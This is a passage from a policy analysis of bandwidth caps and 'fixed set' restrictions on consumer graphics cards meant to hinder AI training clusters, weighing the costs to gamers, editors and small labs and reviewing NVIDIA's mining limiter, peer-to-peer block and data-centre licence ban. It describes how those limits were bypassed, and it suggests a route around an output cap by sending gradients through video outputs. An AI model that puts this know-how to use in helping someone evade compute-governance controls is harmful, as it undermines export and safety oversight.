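In a desktop with one graphics card, the simplest fixed set is the card alone. Everything else, including the computer's processor, is outside the set. A wider set could include the processor and the network adapter, but their makers would have to add compatible security features and agree on who signs the list.

The owner of a workstation with two cards may want them to work together at full speed. People often buy the second card later, or second-hand, so a list fixed at the factory would not work. Ordinary motherboards already restrict such pairs. Puget Systems' *Impact of PCIe 5.0 Bandwidth on GPU Content Creation Performance* compared eight boards, most of them best-sellers. On six of them, a second card gets at most 8 GB a second, while an RTX 5090 can use 64 GB a second. The other two, which Puget prefers, can run two cards at 32 GB a second each.

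A laptop comes closest to the product that the Commerce Department imagined, because one manufacturer chooses the parts, solders most of them in place, and could record the whole set before selling the machine. But many laptops, unlike most desktops, need a fast link to send every finished frame from the graphics card to a second graphics chip, usually part of the processor, which drives the screen.

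### Four places to put the limit

**Capping the card's host link** is the simplest option. The GPU would count the data passing through its PCIe slot and keep the transfer speed below a set limit. This needs no list of partners and works the same way in any computer, but it would slow games as well as clusters.

**Pairing cards** would let two cards authenticate each other and then exchange encrypted data at full speed. Each card would have to be limited to one partner, because if each could have two, forty cards could form a chain, which is enough for pipeline parallelism.

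The processor is a bigger problem for pairing. A game needs a fast link between the card and the processor, but a cluster can use that link too, because the processor can forward anything it receives to another machine. If the manufacturer caps the link, the owner of a pair is no better off for gaming than the owner of a single capped card.

Many people with two cards would gain little from pairing anyway, because their cards exchange little data. For example, if someone runs a 70-billion-parameter model at home with half the layers on each card, the cards exchange about 16 kilobytes per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is less than 1 MB a second.

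**Blocking direct card-to-card traffic** forces data to pass through the computer's main memory, which adds delay. NVIDIA's drivers already impose this block on gaming cards, though *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes modified drivers that removed it from the RTX 4090. A block built into the chip would be harder to remove, but data could still pass through main memory, which can easily carry a pipeline's traffic.

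**Authenticating the whole computer** would allow the limit to apply only to traffic leaving the machine. The card would allow full-speed transfers through its slot only after verifying that the processor, operating system and network adapter would cap outgoing traffic. Textures could then move at full speed inside the machine, while the cap would slow gradients sent to another building.

Some of this technology is already in gaming PCs. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes that many multiplayer games work with a Trusted Platform Module to prevent cheating. But a PC has many ways to send data out, including Wi-Fi, USB ports and spare slots. An owner could add a ten-gigabit network card, which carries 1.25 GB a second. The operating system would have to cap the data rate of every such device or refuse to use it.

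### What owners need from the link

Several testers have deliberately slowed a card's slot to measure the effect on performance. TechPowerUp found that an RTX 5090 lost about 1% of its gaming performance at 32 GB a second, half its normal link speed. The losses grew quickly below 16 GB a second. They were larger at low screen resolutions, because the card draws more frames a second and needs new data for each one.

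Cheaper cards can be less sensitive to reduced PCIe bandwidth. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5060 Ti PCIe Lanes Problem* tested a mid-range card that sometimes started with only one of its eight PCIe lanes working, which left it about 4 GB a second of bandwidth. With one lane, the card was usually up to 8% slower than normal, and about 20% slower in the worst case, a racing game.

A card with little memory loses more performance on a slow link because it has to keep fetching data that doesn't fit in its memory. Tom's Hardware's *AMD RX 6500 XT PCIe 3.0 vs. 4.0 Tested* compared a 4 GB card at two link speeds, one half as fast as the other. The slower link reduced performance by about 8% at medium settings and 23% at the highest settings, which needed more than 4 GB.

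There is less evidence about a cap of 1 GB a second. TechPowerUp's *GeForce GTX 980 PCI-Express Scaling* tested a much older card at that speed and found performance losses of up to 25%, except in *Ryse: Son of Rome*, which ran at less than a third of its normal speed. A modern card would probably lose more, since it draws more frames and more detailed scenes.

In *Are PCI-e x1 Risers Usable for Cycles GPU Rendering?*, a hobbyist ran an RTX 2070 on a single PCIe lane, which carries about 1 GB a second at best. Long renders in Blender, a 3D graphics program, took only about 5% longer because the card loaded the scene once and then worked from its own memory. But the hobbyist reported "major lag" when the same card also ran the display.

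Video editors would notice a cap sooner than most gamers. Puget Systems found that an RTX 5090 ran the editing program DaVinci Resolve at 75% of full speed with an 8 GB/s link and at 54% with a 4 GB/s link. With video formats that store each frame separately, the 4 GB/s link reduced it to about 30%. Link speed had no clear effect on Blender or a small language model, because all their data fitted on the card.

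In laptops that copy frames out of the graphics card, the screen's resolution and refresh rate determine the minimum bandwidth needed. A 4K frame has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels of four bytes each, so copying 60 frames a second requires about 2 GB a second. A cap of 1 GB a second would limit the screen to 30 frames a second, even if the game sent nothing else out of the card. Lower-resolution gaming screens can need more because they refresh faster. A 2,560 × 1,600 screen at 240 frames a second needs 3.9 GB a second.

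This copying already reduces performance. Microsoft's *Optimizing hybrid laptop performance with Cross Adapter Scan-Out (CASO)* (2023) explains that Windows used to copy each frame twice, once from the graphics card to shared memory and again to the second chip. Removing one copy raised frame rates by an average of about 16% in Microsoft's tests. Some laptops avoid the transfer with a switch, called a mux, that connects the card directly to the screen. NVIDIA's *How Advanced Optimus Delivers Max Performance With Optimal Battery Life* reports gains of 11% to 27% or more from bypassing the second chip.

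External graphics cards, which connect to a laptop by cable, can be worse off. *Fixing Multi-GPU performance, part 1* (Xaver, 2026) describes one with its own monitor attached. The Linux software still sent every frame to the laptop and back, which would have required 3.5 GB a second in each direction at the monitor's full 120 frames a second. A very simple test program ran at only 55 frames a second. New software that avoided the copying raised this to 120, and raised the game *Cyberpunk 2077* from 27 frames a second to 50.

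### What a cluster needs

In the Commerce Department's example, 256 chips shared an allowance of 1 GB a second, or about 4 MB a second each. Under the same cap, a single gaming card would have the full 1 GB a second to itself, 256 times as much per chip. Relative to computing power, its allowance would be about 770 times as large, because an H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090.

A cap that loose would barely affect pipeline parallelism, which *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) describes as particularly effective for devices without fast links.

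Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model runs on a line of 40 cards as fast as the RTX 4090, with two of its 80 layers on each. An RTX 4090 can perform about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode normally used for training. If each card achieves 40% of that, the line processes about 6,300 tokens a second. For each token, a card in the middle sends 16 kilobytes of results to the next card and 16 kilobytes of corrections to the previous one. It sends a total of about 0.2 GB a second, a fifth of the cap.

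The weakest assumption here is that the cards have enough memory. Forty RTX 4090s have 960 GB in total, less than the 1,120 GB this model needs with the common training method. The operator could use 32 GB RTX 5090s or converted 48 GB cards, choose a training method that uses less memory, or keep some of the data in the computers' main memory. Keeping data in main memory would add traffic to the slot, but the other options would not necessarily do so.

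The speed is also uncertain. A faster but less accurate arithmetic mode could double the traffic to 0.4 GB a second, while time spent waiting for other cards would reduce it. Either way, the traffic would stay well below a cap of 1 GB a second.

One line of 40 cards would need about 75 years to process as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A cluster of 10,000 cards could run 250 lines at once, but the lines would have to synchronise their gradients. Each card would handle only the gradient for its own two layers and send about 7 GB per training step.

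With 10 million tokens per step, as in the earlier example, each line would process 40,000 tokens in about 6.4 seconds. Exchanging the gradients at 1 GB a second would take another 7 seconds. The cap would therefore roughly halve the cluster's speed. A determined operator could offset this by doubling the number of cards.

### Whether one cap can serve both aims

For gaming cards, the tests and the example above give a rough version of the bandwidth analysis that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found missing. The table shows how much speed each user would lose if a manufacturer capped the slot in both directions.

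| Cap per card, each way | RTX 5090 games at 1080p | RTX 5090 games at 4K | DaVinci Resolve | 10,000-card cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB/s | 4% | 2% | about 10% | 6% |
| 8 GB/s | 11% | 6% | 25% | 12% |
| 4 GB/s | 26% | 16% | 46% | 22% |
| 1 GB/s | not tested | not tested | not tested | 52% |
| 0.1 GB/s | not tested | not tested | not tested | 92% |
| 0.004 GB/s | not tested | not tested | not tested | 99.7% |

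At 4 GB a second, the cap slows a game running at 1080p more than it slows the cluster. The comparison probably overstates the cluster's slowdown, because it assumes that the cards stop calculating while they exchange gradients. Good engineers could overlap calculation with the exchange, and at 2 GB a second or more they could in principle hide the whole delay.

The cap would have to be far below 1 GB a second to make the cluster nearly useless. At 0.1 GB a second, filling an RTX 5090's memory would take more than five minutes, and a laptop could copy only three 4K frames a second. No single cap on the slot can therefore stop the cluster without impairing the owner's ordinary use of the card.

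**Limiting only the card's output** works better for desktops. Games mostly send data into the card, and the finished picture normally goes straight to the monitor without crossing the slot. TechPowerUp notes that games that finish the image on the processor are an exception. Cards in a cluster have to send as much data as they receive, so an output cap of 0.1 GB a second would still cut the cluster's speed by 92%. The published tests slowed both directions together, so they don't show how much output bandwidth a modern game needs.

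An output cap would still be unworkable for laptops that copy frames and for many video editors. Someone building a cluster could also bypass it through the monitor sockets, by encoding gradients as coloured pixels and using a video capture device to feed them into the next computer. At three bytes per pixel, uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames a second carries about 1.5 GB a second, seven times what a card in the pipeline sends. This setup would be awkward to build, but anyone designing an output cap would have to prevent it.

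**A daily quota** would allow short bursts at full speed while limiting the total. A laptop that copies 4K frames for four hours sends about 29 TB. If the quota allowed that much, the cluster could spread the same amount over 24 hours and run at about a quarter of its full speed.

A desktop with its monitor plugged into the card could have a much smaller output quota. With a quota of 1 TB a day, the cluster would run more than 100 times slower. But a video editor who sends uncompressed 4K frames back to the processor could use it up in less than nine minutes. The chip would also need a protected clock and counter, or the owner could reset the quota by switching the computer off.

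A larger set helps only if its members share the cap. If eight cards shared 1 GB a second, the cluster's speed would fall to about a tenth. But someone with one card would still be limited to 1 GB a second for games. Including the rest of the computer in the set would help more, but that requires authenticating the whole machine.

A limit at the machine's outer edge could be set to match a one-gigabit home connection, or 0.125 GB a second. The example cluster would then run at about 10% of full speed with one card in each computer, and at little more than 1% with eight. Games could still use the fast slot, so this option separates gaming from clustering better than the others do. However, it requires the most cooperation between companies and gives them the most control over the owner's computer. Training methods that exchange less data would also make the limit less effective.

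### Resale, repair and upgrades

A cap on a single card would stay the same when the card changed owners, so the transfer would need no paperwork. Pairing or whole-computer authentication would require somebody to approve the change to the set whenever an owner sold a card, replaced a broken motherboard or bought a new processor.

Letting owners approve their own changes would be convenient, but it would also let cluster builders approve theirs. A manufacturer might allow two new partners a year, which would be enough for most households but not for a repair shop that tests many cards. This limit would protect against repeated changes, but a cluster builder may need to arrange the cards only once, so exclusive pairs would still be necessary.

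Old parts would be another obstacle because a processor without the required security features could not join the set. Buying a new card might therefore mean replacing a working computer. The manufacturer could let the card run at full speed in older computers, but a cluster builder would then buy old computers to avoid the limit.

Authentication inside one computer could work offline. The manufacturer would have to sign a new partner's identity, but the owner could download the signature on another device and transfer it by USB stick. If the manufacturer closed down or stopped supporting the card, the owner could no longer get new signatures. The card would then need a safe fallback, such as running at reduced speed, but any speed low enough to stop a cluster would also be too low for games.

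### Open-source drivers

A limit built into the chip would not depend on the driver, the software that lets an operating system use the card, so Linux users could still modify their drivers without affecting the limit.

Whole-computer authentication would be much more restrictive, because the card would need proof that the operating system and drivers enforced the limit. It could prevent work like Xaver's improvement for external cards, which required changes to open-source graphics drivers and to KWin, the software that manages windows on a popular Linux desktop. The developers had working versions about two years after Xaver first proposed the change. They could not have tested such software at full speed on a computer that accepted only approved versions unless the manufacturer gave developers an exemption, which attackers would also try to obtain.

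### Small laboratories

A fixed set is meant to prevent people from clustering consumer graphics cards, but some legitimate researchers do this on a small scale. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small laboratory that trained a language model on a cluster of RTX 5090s to save money. The laboratory calculated that the cards offered about 2.7 times as much 16-bit or 8-bit computing power per dollar as H200s. It also could not get NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre chips because of "policy and cost constraints".

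The lack of NVLink was a limitation, but the model was small enough for the cards to reach about 73% of their theoretical speed. A gradient for two billion parameters is 4 GB, so exchanging it at 1 GB a second would take four to eight seconds. A large organisation could hire engineers to redesign the training around the cap, while a small laboratory might have to give up or pay for data-centre chips.

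A cap on the slot could also affect researchers with only one computer. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes adapting Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, on a server with eight RTX 4090s, each with a 32 GB/s PCIe link. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 470 GB. The cards have 192 GB between them, so much of the model would have to stay in main memory. Sending the whole model to the cards once, an eighth to each, takes about two seconds at full speed but would take almost a minute if each link were capped at 1 GB/s.

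A regulator could exempt universities and small companies, but researchers would have to apply for something they can now buy in a shop. Whole-computer authentication would burden experiments on one server less, because their traffic would stay inside the machine.

### Cards already sold

None of the four options would slow the cards that people already own. Rohlf argues that a hardware restriction provides no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary will choose the easiest source of computing power. This overstates the problem for a very large cluster, since the supply of old cards is finite and each new generation makes them less attractive. But the objection is strong in the first few years, when second-hand cards would be nearly as fast as new ones and have no cap.

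The restriction could make old cards more valuable, and gamers and laboratories would have to compete with cluster builders for them. Owners of new cards would bear the burden of a rule that others could still avoid.

### Who controls the card

Rohlf compares these mechanisms to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films or games they have bought. In both cases, a device enforces someone else's rules against its owner. Owners could reasonably object that they paid for the whole card and have done nothing to justify the restriction.

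One reply is that people already accept restricted devices. CNAS gives the example of the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps. But that restriction also protects the phone's owner from malicious software. A bandwidth cap gives a gamer no such benefit, so its supporters would have to justify it by its benefit to everyone else and show that it would stop dangerous clusters.

Another objection is that the manufacturer could exploit its control. It might refuse to pair its cards with a competitor's products, charge for a faster link, or stop approving second-hand cards. IAPS points out that GPU makers already have a commercial reason to make gaming cards less suitable for large AI jobs, because businesses then have to buy more expensive products. They could use a security rule as an excuse to restrict the cards further.

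A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the standard, applying it to every manufacturer and banning fees for changing a set. It could also require a permanent cap that nobody can adjust remotely. CNAS argues that hardware controls do not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and a permanent cap would need neither.

A permanent cap could not be corrected if it turned out to be too low. TechPowerUp tested the GTX 980 and found that some of the latest games were much more sensitive to link speed than older ones. A limit that seemed harmless when a card went on sale could therefore become a problem during the card's lifetime. An adjustable cap would avoid this, but it would give someone other than the owner continuing power over the card.

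### The case for leaving gaming cards out

CNAS recommends putting governance mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips. It accepts that "some limited mechanisms" might be useful on gaming cards if these became subject to export controls, but would prefer manufacturers to make the two kinds of chip more distinct so that gaming cards don't need them.

CNAS treated such controls as a future possibility, but the October 2023 rule already covered the RTX 4090. CNAS's condition for considering limited mechanisms is therefore at least partly met for the fastest cards. The alternative CNAS prefers has also made some progress. NVIDIA reduced the AI speed of the RTX 5090 D, which hurt gamers far less than a cap on the slot would. But *Puro-2B* shows that an unrestricted RTX 5090 is still attractive for training small models.

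In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think an international agreement could probably exempt gaming cards from FlexHEG, the design that puts a guarantee processor beside each AI chip. Their proposed exemption would require reasonable efforts to make the cards less useful for large-scale computing, and measures to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them for clusters.

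The first condition allows for a fixed set or, as CNAS suggests, for making gaming chips more distinct. Aarne and Petrie suggest that distributors could be required to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers, as a check for stockpiling.

They expect governments and large companies to avoid gaming cards because data-centre inspections and intelligence agencies would probably notice any large-scale use. They also doubt that enough gaming cards exist for a serious stockpile, and think it will probably never be feasible to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. IAPS's stockpile forecast was less reassuring about the supply of cards.

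The exemption also depends on the rest of the agreement. Without inspections and a register of data centres, a warehouse of gaming cards would be much easier to hide. Export controls alone don't provide those safeguards.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that criminals or other malicious users could still get small numbers of cards and use them to run or adapt existing models. They expect FlexHEG to keep such users from obtaining the parameters of powerful models, but that would not help when developers publish the parameters. Qwen3-235B, which *RoundPipe* adapted on eight gaming cards, is one such published model. A fixed set of eight cards would not prevent its misuse either.

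Even if small numbers of cards proved dangerous, Aarne and Petrie doubt that new restrictions would help much, because recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. They think the benefits would probably not justify the administrative costs and the harm to trade and access to computing. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest encouraging manufacturers to sell most consumer AI chips in a more limited form, like games consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking could encourage this, and people who needed those features could still buy them.

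## Nvidia's own restrictions on gaming cards

No gaming card has a fixed set, but NVIDIA has restricted its gaming cards in other ways for commercial reasons. In 2021 it reduced their speed at cryptocurrency mining. It has also made it harder to use several cards together, and its driver licence bars their use in data centres. These restrictions are the closest thing to field tests of a limit on consumer cards, because NVIDIA sold the cards to the public and many owners wanted to remove the limits.

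### How the mining limiter worked

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Miners earned Ethereum by repeating a calculation called hashing, so their income from a card depended on its hash rate, the number of hashes it performed each second. Ryan Smith of the hardware site AnandTech estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could make around $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a miner would have recovered the card's announced price of $329 in just over two months.

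NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of mining cards without display outputs. It later named the restriction on the RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate, or LHR.

Every Ethereum miner ran the same algorithm, which constantly read data from unpredictable places in the card's memory, and the speed of that memory determined the hash rate. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, noted that this made mining easy to tell apart from games and even from other kinds of computing. The limiter also checked for circumstantial signs of a mining machine, such as a card with only one PCIe lane connected or no monitor attached.

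The detection was in the driver, so an owner might have avoided it by installing a different one. NVIDIA tried to prevent this with what it called a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (the firmware that starts it up). The card checked NVIDIA's signature on both the BIOS and the driver. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then changed its statement to say that "end users" could not remove it.

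### How the limiter failed

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 launched, NVIDIA mistakenly released a test driver, version 470.05, without the full limiter. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

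NVIDIA could fix this only on new cards. From mid-May, it shipped RTX 3060s that required a newer driver. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) guessed that the company had permanently set tiny fuses in the chip to make it reject older versions of the BIOS. The new BIOS would then reject the faulty driver.

Later that month, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the cards' boxes and shop listings carried an LHR label. Cards already sold kept their full speed. The RTX 3090 never had the limiter, because its $1,500 price made it less attractive to miners.

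The LHR cards' recognition of mining proved imperfect in August 2021, when an update to the mining program NBMiner raised their Ethereum speed from 50% of normal to about 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time.

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's systems. NVIDIA confirmed to Fox Business that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and were leaking it online (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*). Lapsus$ threatened to sell or publish schematics, drivers and other internal data unless NVIDIA removed its hash rate limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. It later demanded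 that NVIDIA make its drivers open source (Computing, *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*).

There were also unconfirmed suggestions that the group was selling a bypass. No public evidence connects the theft to the bypasses that followed, but it was the kind of theft that Rohlf later warned about.

In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored nearly all LHR cards to full speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes the site's own test, in which the software raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 million hashes a second to about 109 million. The 12 GB RTX 3080 was still restricted because it had a newer version of the limiter. Within weeks, NiceHash had recovered 90% of the speed of cards with that version, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050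 and 3080 12GB*. The software worked with Nvidia's ordinary drivers, so miners did not need leaked or altered ones.

In October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining, a user found that a new NVIDIA driver no longer slowed mining on an RTX 3080 Ti. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that NVIDIA had not mentioned the change in its release notes, and suggested that the company was trying to clear unsold stock.

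### What the limiter achieved

The limiter "somewhat limited the appeal" of the cards to miners, Shilov judged in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. After the repair in May 2021, most LHR cards mined Ethereum at least 30% slower for almost a year. By the time of the full bypass, card prices were falling and an RTX 3080 Ti would have taken nearly a year of mining to pay for itself, so the bypass probably made little difference to gamers.

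A fixed-set restriction would have to reduce performance by much more than 30%. A 30% loss can make mining unprofitable, but a well-funded AI developer could make up for it by buying 43% more cards.

The limiter barely affected ordinary owners. Smith had not seen it slow anything except Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060, and NVIDIA said games and other computing ran as before. It may have affected at least one other currency, since Shilov mentions that software for mining Ergo had its own LHR unlocker. Some people who tried to remove the limit fared worse, because one supposed "LHR Mining Unlocker" turned out to be malware.

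### Removing NVLink and direct transfers

NVIDIA has also reduced the ways gaming cards can exchange data. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, had an NVLink connector that could join it to one other card. NVIDIA left the connector off the RTX 4090 in 2022, and the RTX 5090 doesn't have one either. Its removal matters most to people with two cards in a workstation, because a cluster of thousands of RTX 3090s would still have needed an ordinary network to join the pairs.

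In a direct transfer over PCIe, also called peer-to-peer, one card reads or writes another's memory without first copying the data into the computer's main memory. *Why bother with NCCL P2P?* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's communication software uses this route when it is available and otherwise falls back to slower ones.

Some buyers of the RTX 4090 discovered by accident that direct transfers between cards did not work. The driver reported that two cards could use them, but NVIDIA's own test programs failed, as users complained in the NVIDIA forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*. NVIDIA replied that the card did not support the feature and that the driver should not have reported that it did. In *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*, a user of the AI software PyTorch passed on the reply and called it a disappointment for people who had bought several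 cards for machine learning. Later drivers correctly listed the feature as unavailable.

The hardware could always make direct transfers. NVIDIA's block on them was weak because it existed only in the driver, and the chip did not stop a modified driver from removing it. In 2024, tinygrad, a small company that makes AI software, published a modified driver that restored direct transfers. It had changed the part of NVIDIA's Linux driver whose source code is public. By 2 May, a programmer, morgangiraud (2024), was sharing advice on installing the modified driver.

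*Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) describes a community-modified version of Nvidia's driver and reports that Nvidia blocks direct transfers between cards on the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. Its author believes the company does this purely to sell more professional cards, which have the feature enabled.

The block may not slow AI work much. In *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user split a language model between two RTX 5090s with tensor parallelism and ran it with direct transfers on and off. Direct transfers improved the results by an average of 2.7%. The user timed each setting once, so the gain could be partly chance, and training on more cards might benefit more. But tensor parallelism depends heavily on fast links, so the result suggests that blocking direct transfers would be a poor way to stop a cluster.

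### The reported lock on the RTX 5090 D

Before NVIDIA released the RTX 5090 D for China in January 2025, reports suggested that it would have a much stronger restriction. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* described a claim that the card would lock itself after three seconds of certain work, including AI and mining, and would not work alongside other cards.

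The claim came from one post on Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum. According to the translation in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance*, the poster wrote that NVIDIA had blocked the use of several cards together, even under Linux, but that games and video editing were unaffected. The poster was unsure whether the lock also applied to the ordinary RTX 5090. The test with two ordinary cards shows that it does not. No known test or NVIDIA statement confirms that the 5090 D has such a lock.

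The confirmed restriction on Nvidia's China-specific RTX 5090D is a cut in AI speed that brought the card just below the export threshold. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports a 29% cut.

It is not publicly known whether NVIDIA made the cut in the chip or in software. In *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, written before the launch, HWCooling expected a software limit like LHR and doubted it would last. It warned that NVIDIA could again leak a driver without the restriction, and that this time government spies might also try to break it. Nearly two years after the launch, there is no known report of anyone restoring the full AI speed.

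### The ban on data centres

Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA added a clause to the driver licence for its gaming cards. The Register (2018) reported that the software was now "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, such as cryptocurrency mining. A company could therefore use gaming cards in a data centre to mine Ethereum but not to train AI models.

NVIDIA said it had not built the cards for data centres. Many customers suspected it wanted them to buy its more expensive Tesla cards, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Both explanations could be true, since a gaming card's cooler and shape are poorly suited to a packed server, and NVIDIA earned more from cards designed for one.

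The clause restricts the driver, not the card, but a card is of little use for AI without NVIDIA's software. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on a forum run by the AI computing company Lambda, pointed out that the licence does not define "datacenter". It argued that a small rack in an office would not reasonably count, while a warehouse of servers almost certainly would. Many cases, including university machine rooms, fall between the two.

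The NVIDIA licence dated 25 February 2025 keeps the ban and no longer contains the blockchain exception. It also bars customers from using the driver to provide commercial hosting services and from bypassing any "technical limitation" in the software. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically and must destroy their copies.

The licence is less clear about modified drivers. It allows customers to change the parts that NVIDIA supplies as source code, and tinygrad restored direct transfers by doing so. However, the rule against bypassing technical limitations could forbid that change. If an open-source licence requires its own terms to take priority, those terms override NVIDIA's agreement.

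NVIDIA is not known to have enforced the data-centre ban in court. The 2025 licence sends most disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private, so some enforcement could have gone unnoticed. But the ban has not prevented the large-scale use that O'Gara and colleagues report. To enforce the ban, NVIDIA would first have to find such a cluster, and a company that had smuggled the cards into China would have little reason to fear arbitration in California.

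### Where each limit was and how long it lasted

| Restriction | Where the limit was | How long it held | Who wanted to break it | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite Hash Rate | Driver, with checks by the BIOS and chip | Three weeks until the first failure; 14 months until a full bypass on most cards | Miners | Almost none |
| No NVLink | Hardware | Still in force | Owners of several cards | None with one card; slower transfers with two |
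| No direct transfers | Driver | About a year and a half on the RTX 4090 | AI hobbyists and small laboratories | None with one card |
| No data-centre use | Contract | In force since about 2017, but many customers breach it | Companies seeking cheaper computing power | None at home |

The times partly reflect how much people had to gain. Breaking the mining limiter increased the daily income from every card, and a single program could unlock almost all of them. Fewer people own two RTX 4090s, and restoring direct transfers only made their work somewhat faster. Probably even fewer people would want to break a fixed-set restriction, but some of them would have far more money. A developer with 10,000 cards could afford to pay for a bypass and would have no reason to publish it.

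Smith explains that the limiter also served NVIDIA's own interests. The company wanted miners to buy its more expensive mining cards, and it wanted to avoid a repeat of 2018, when miners glutted the market with used gaming cards. Once Ethereum mining ended, the limiter no longer served either purpose, and NVIDIA dropped it. A fixed set that depended on the manufacturer's goodwill could disappear in the same way. But NVIDIA has a lasting commercial reason to keep gaming cards out of AI clusters, as its data-centre ban shows.

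### Recognising a workload and limiting traffic

The mining limiter had to detect what a program was doing, whereas a fixed set would only have to identify the device at the other end of a link and count the data sent over that link.

A limiter that recognises specific programs can leave ordinary users largely unaffected, because everything it doesn't recognise runs at full speed. But the developer of a restricted program can disguise it from the limiter without changing its results. HWCooling mentions disguised mining programs as one of the ways around LHR. A developer has to do this only once, and everyone else can then download the modified program.

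AI training would be much harder to target than Ethereum mining, because miners all ran one fixed algorithm, while AI developers use many kinds of model and constantly change their methods. Gaming cards also do much the same arithmetic when they use AI to sharpen the picture in a game. Even a limit that detected AI training perfectly would slow a student adapting a small model at home. The student's card differs from one in a cluster in the data it exchanges with other machines.

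A traffic limit directly measures how much data the chip sends. Disguising a 140 GB gradient doesn't make it smaller, so to get around the limit a developer has to send less data or find a route that the chip doesn't count. But the limit also slows innocent programs that send a lot of data, such as video editors, whereas there is no record of the mining limiter slowing any innocent program.

The limiter's check for a single PCIe lane came closest to combining the two approaches. Miners could use a connection this slow because mining needs very little data from the rest of the computer. A cluster for AI training usually needs fast links, so the same check would not detect it.

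### Whether limits in the chip would have lasted longer

If the mining limiter had been entirely in the chip, the faulty driver of March 2021 could not have switched it off. But the chip would still have had to detect mining, and programs that evaded the driver's detection might have evaded the chip's too. NVIDIA could not have improved the detection on cards it had already sold, or removed the limit from them when Ethereum mining ended.

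*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes designs that slow a chip by restricting parts of its memory system, such as the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. In simulations of an A100, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of a reply. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. The extra circuits would be tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements.

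The paper leaves the decision about when to apply these limits to some other system. It suggests that the chip could classify an AI model's behaviour or wait for a signed signal from a trusted authority. Both would be difficult on a gaming card, because classifying behaviour is an unsolved research problem that depends on advances in understanding how models work, and the owner could block the signal by keeping the computer offline. A fixed set needs no such decision, because its cap would always apply to outside traffic.

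Direct transfers are the clearest case where a limit in the chip would have made a difference. If NVIDIA had permanently disabled them in the RTX 4090, tinygrad's driver could not have restored them, just as no driver can add the missing NVLink connection.

None of the known bypasses required opening a chip, so they provide little evidence about how well a fixed set would resist physical attack. Moving a limit from the driver into the chip would stop most of the people who broke NVIDIA's restrictions, but a government or a large company could still try methods that miners never needed.

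The chip could not enforce the data-centre ban as currently written. A card has no reliable way to detect whether it is in a data centre, and the licence does not define the term. A fixed set would instead depend on whether the chip is connected to a permitted partner, which the chip can check.

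## Training runs spread over slow connections

A fixed set hinders only training that moves a lot of data between sets. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging at most a hundredth of the usual data. By March 2026, one project had used such methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, on links slower than the 1 GB/s cap in the Commerce Department's example.

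### Training apart and averaging the changes

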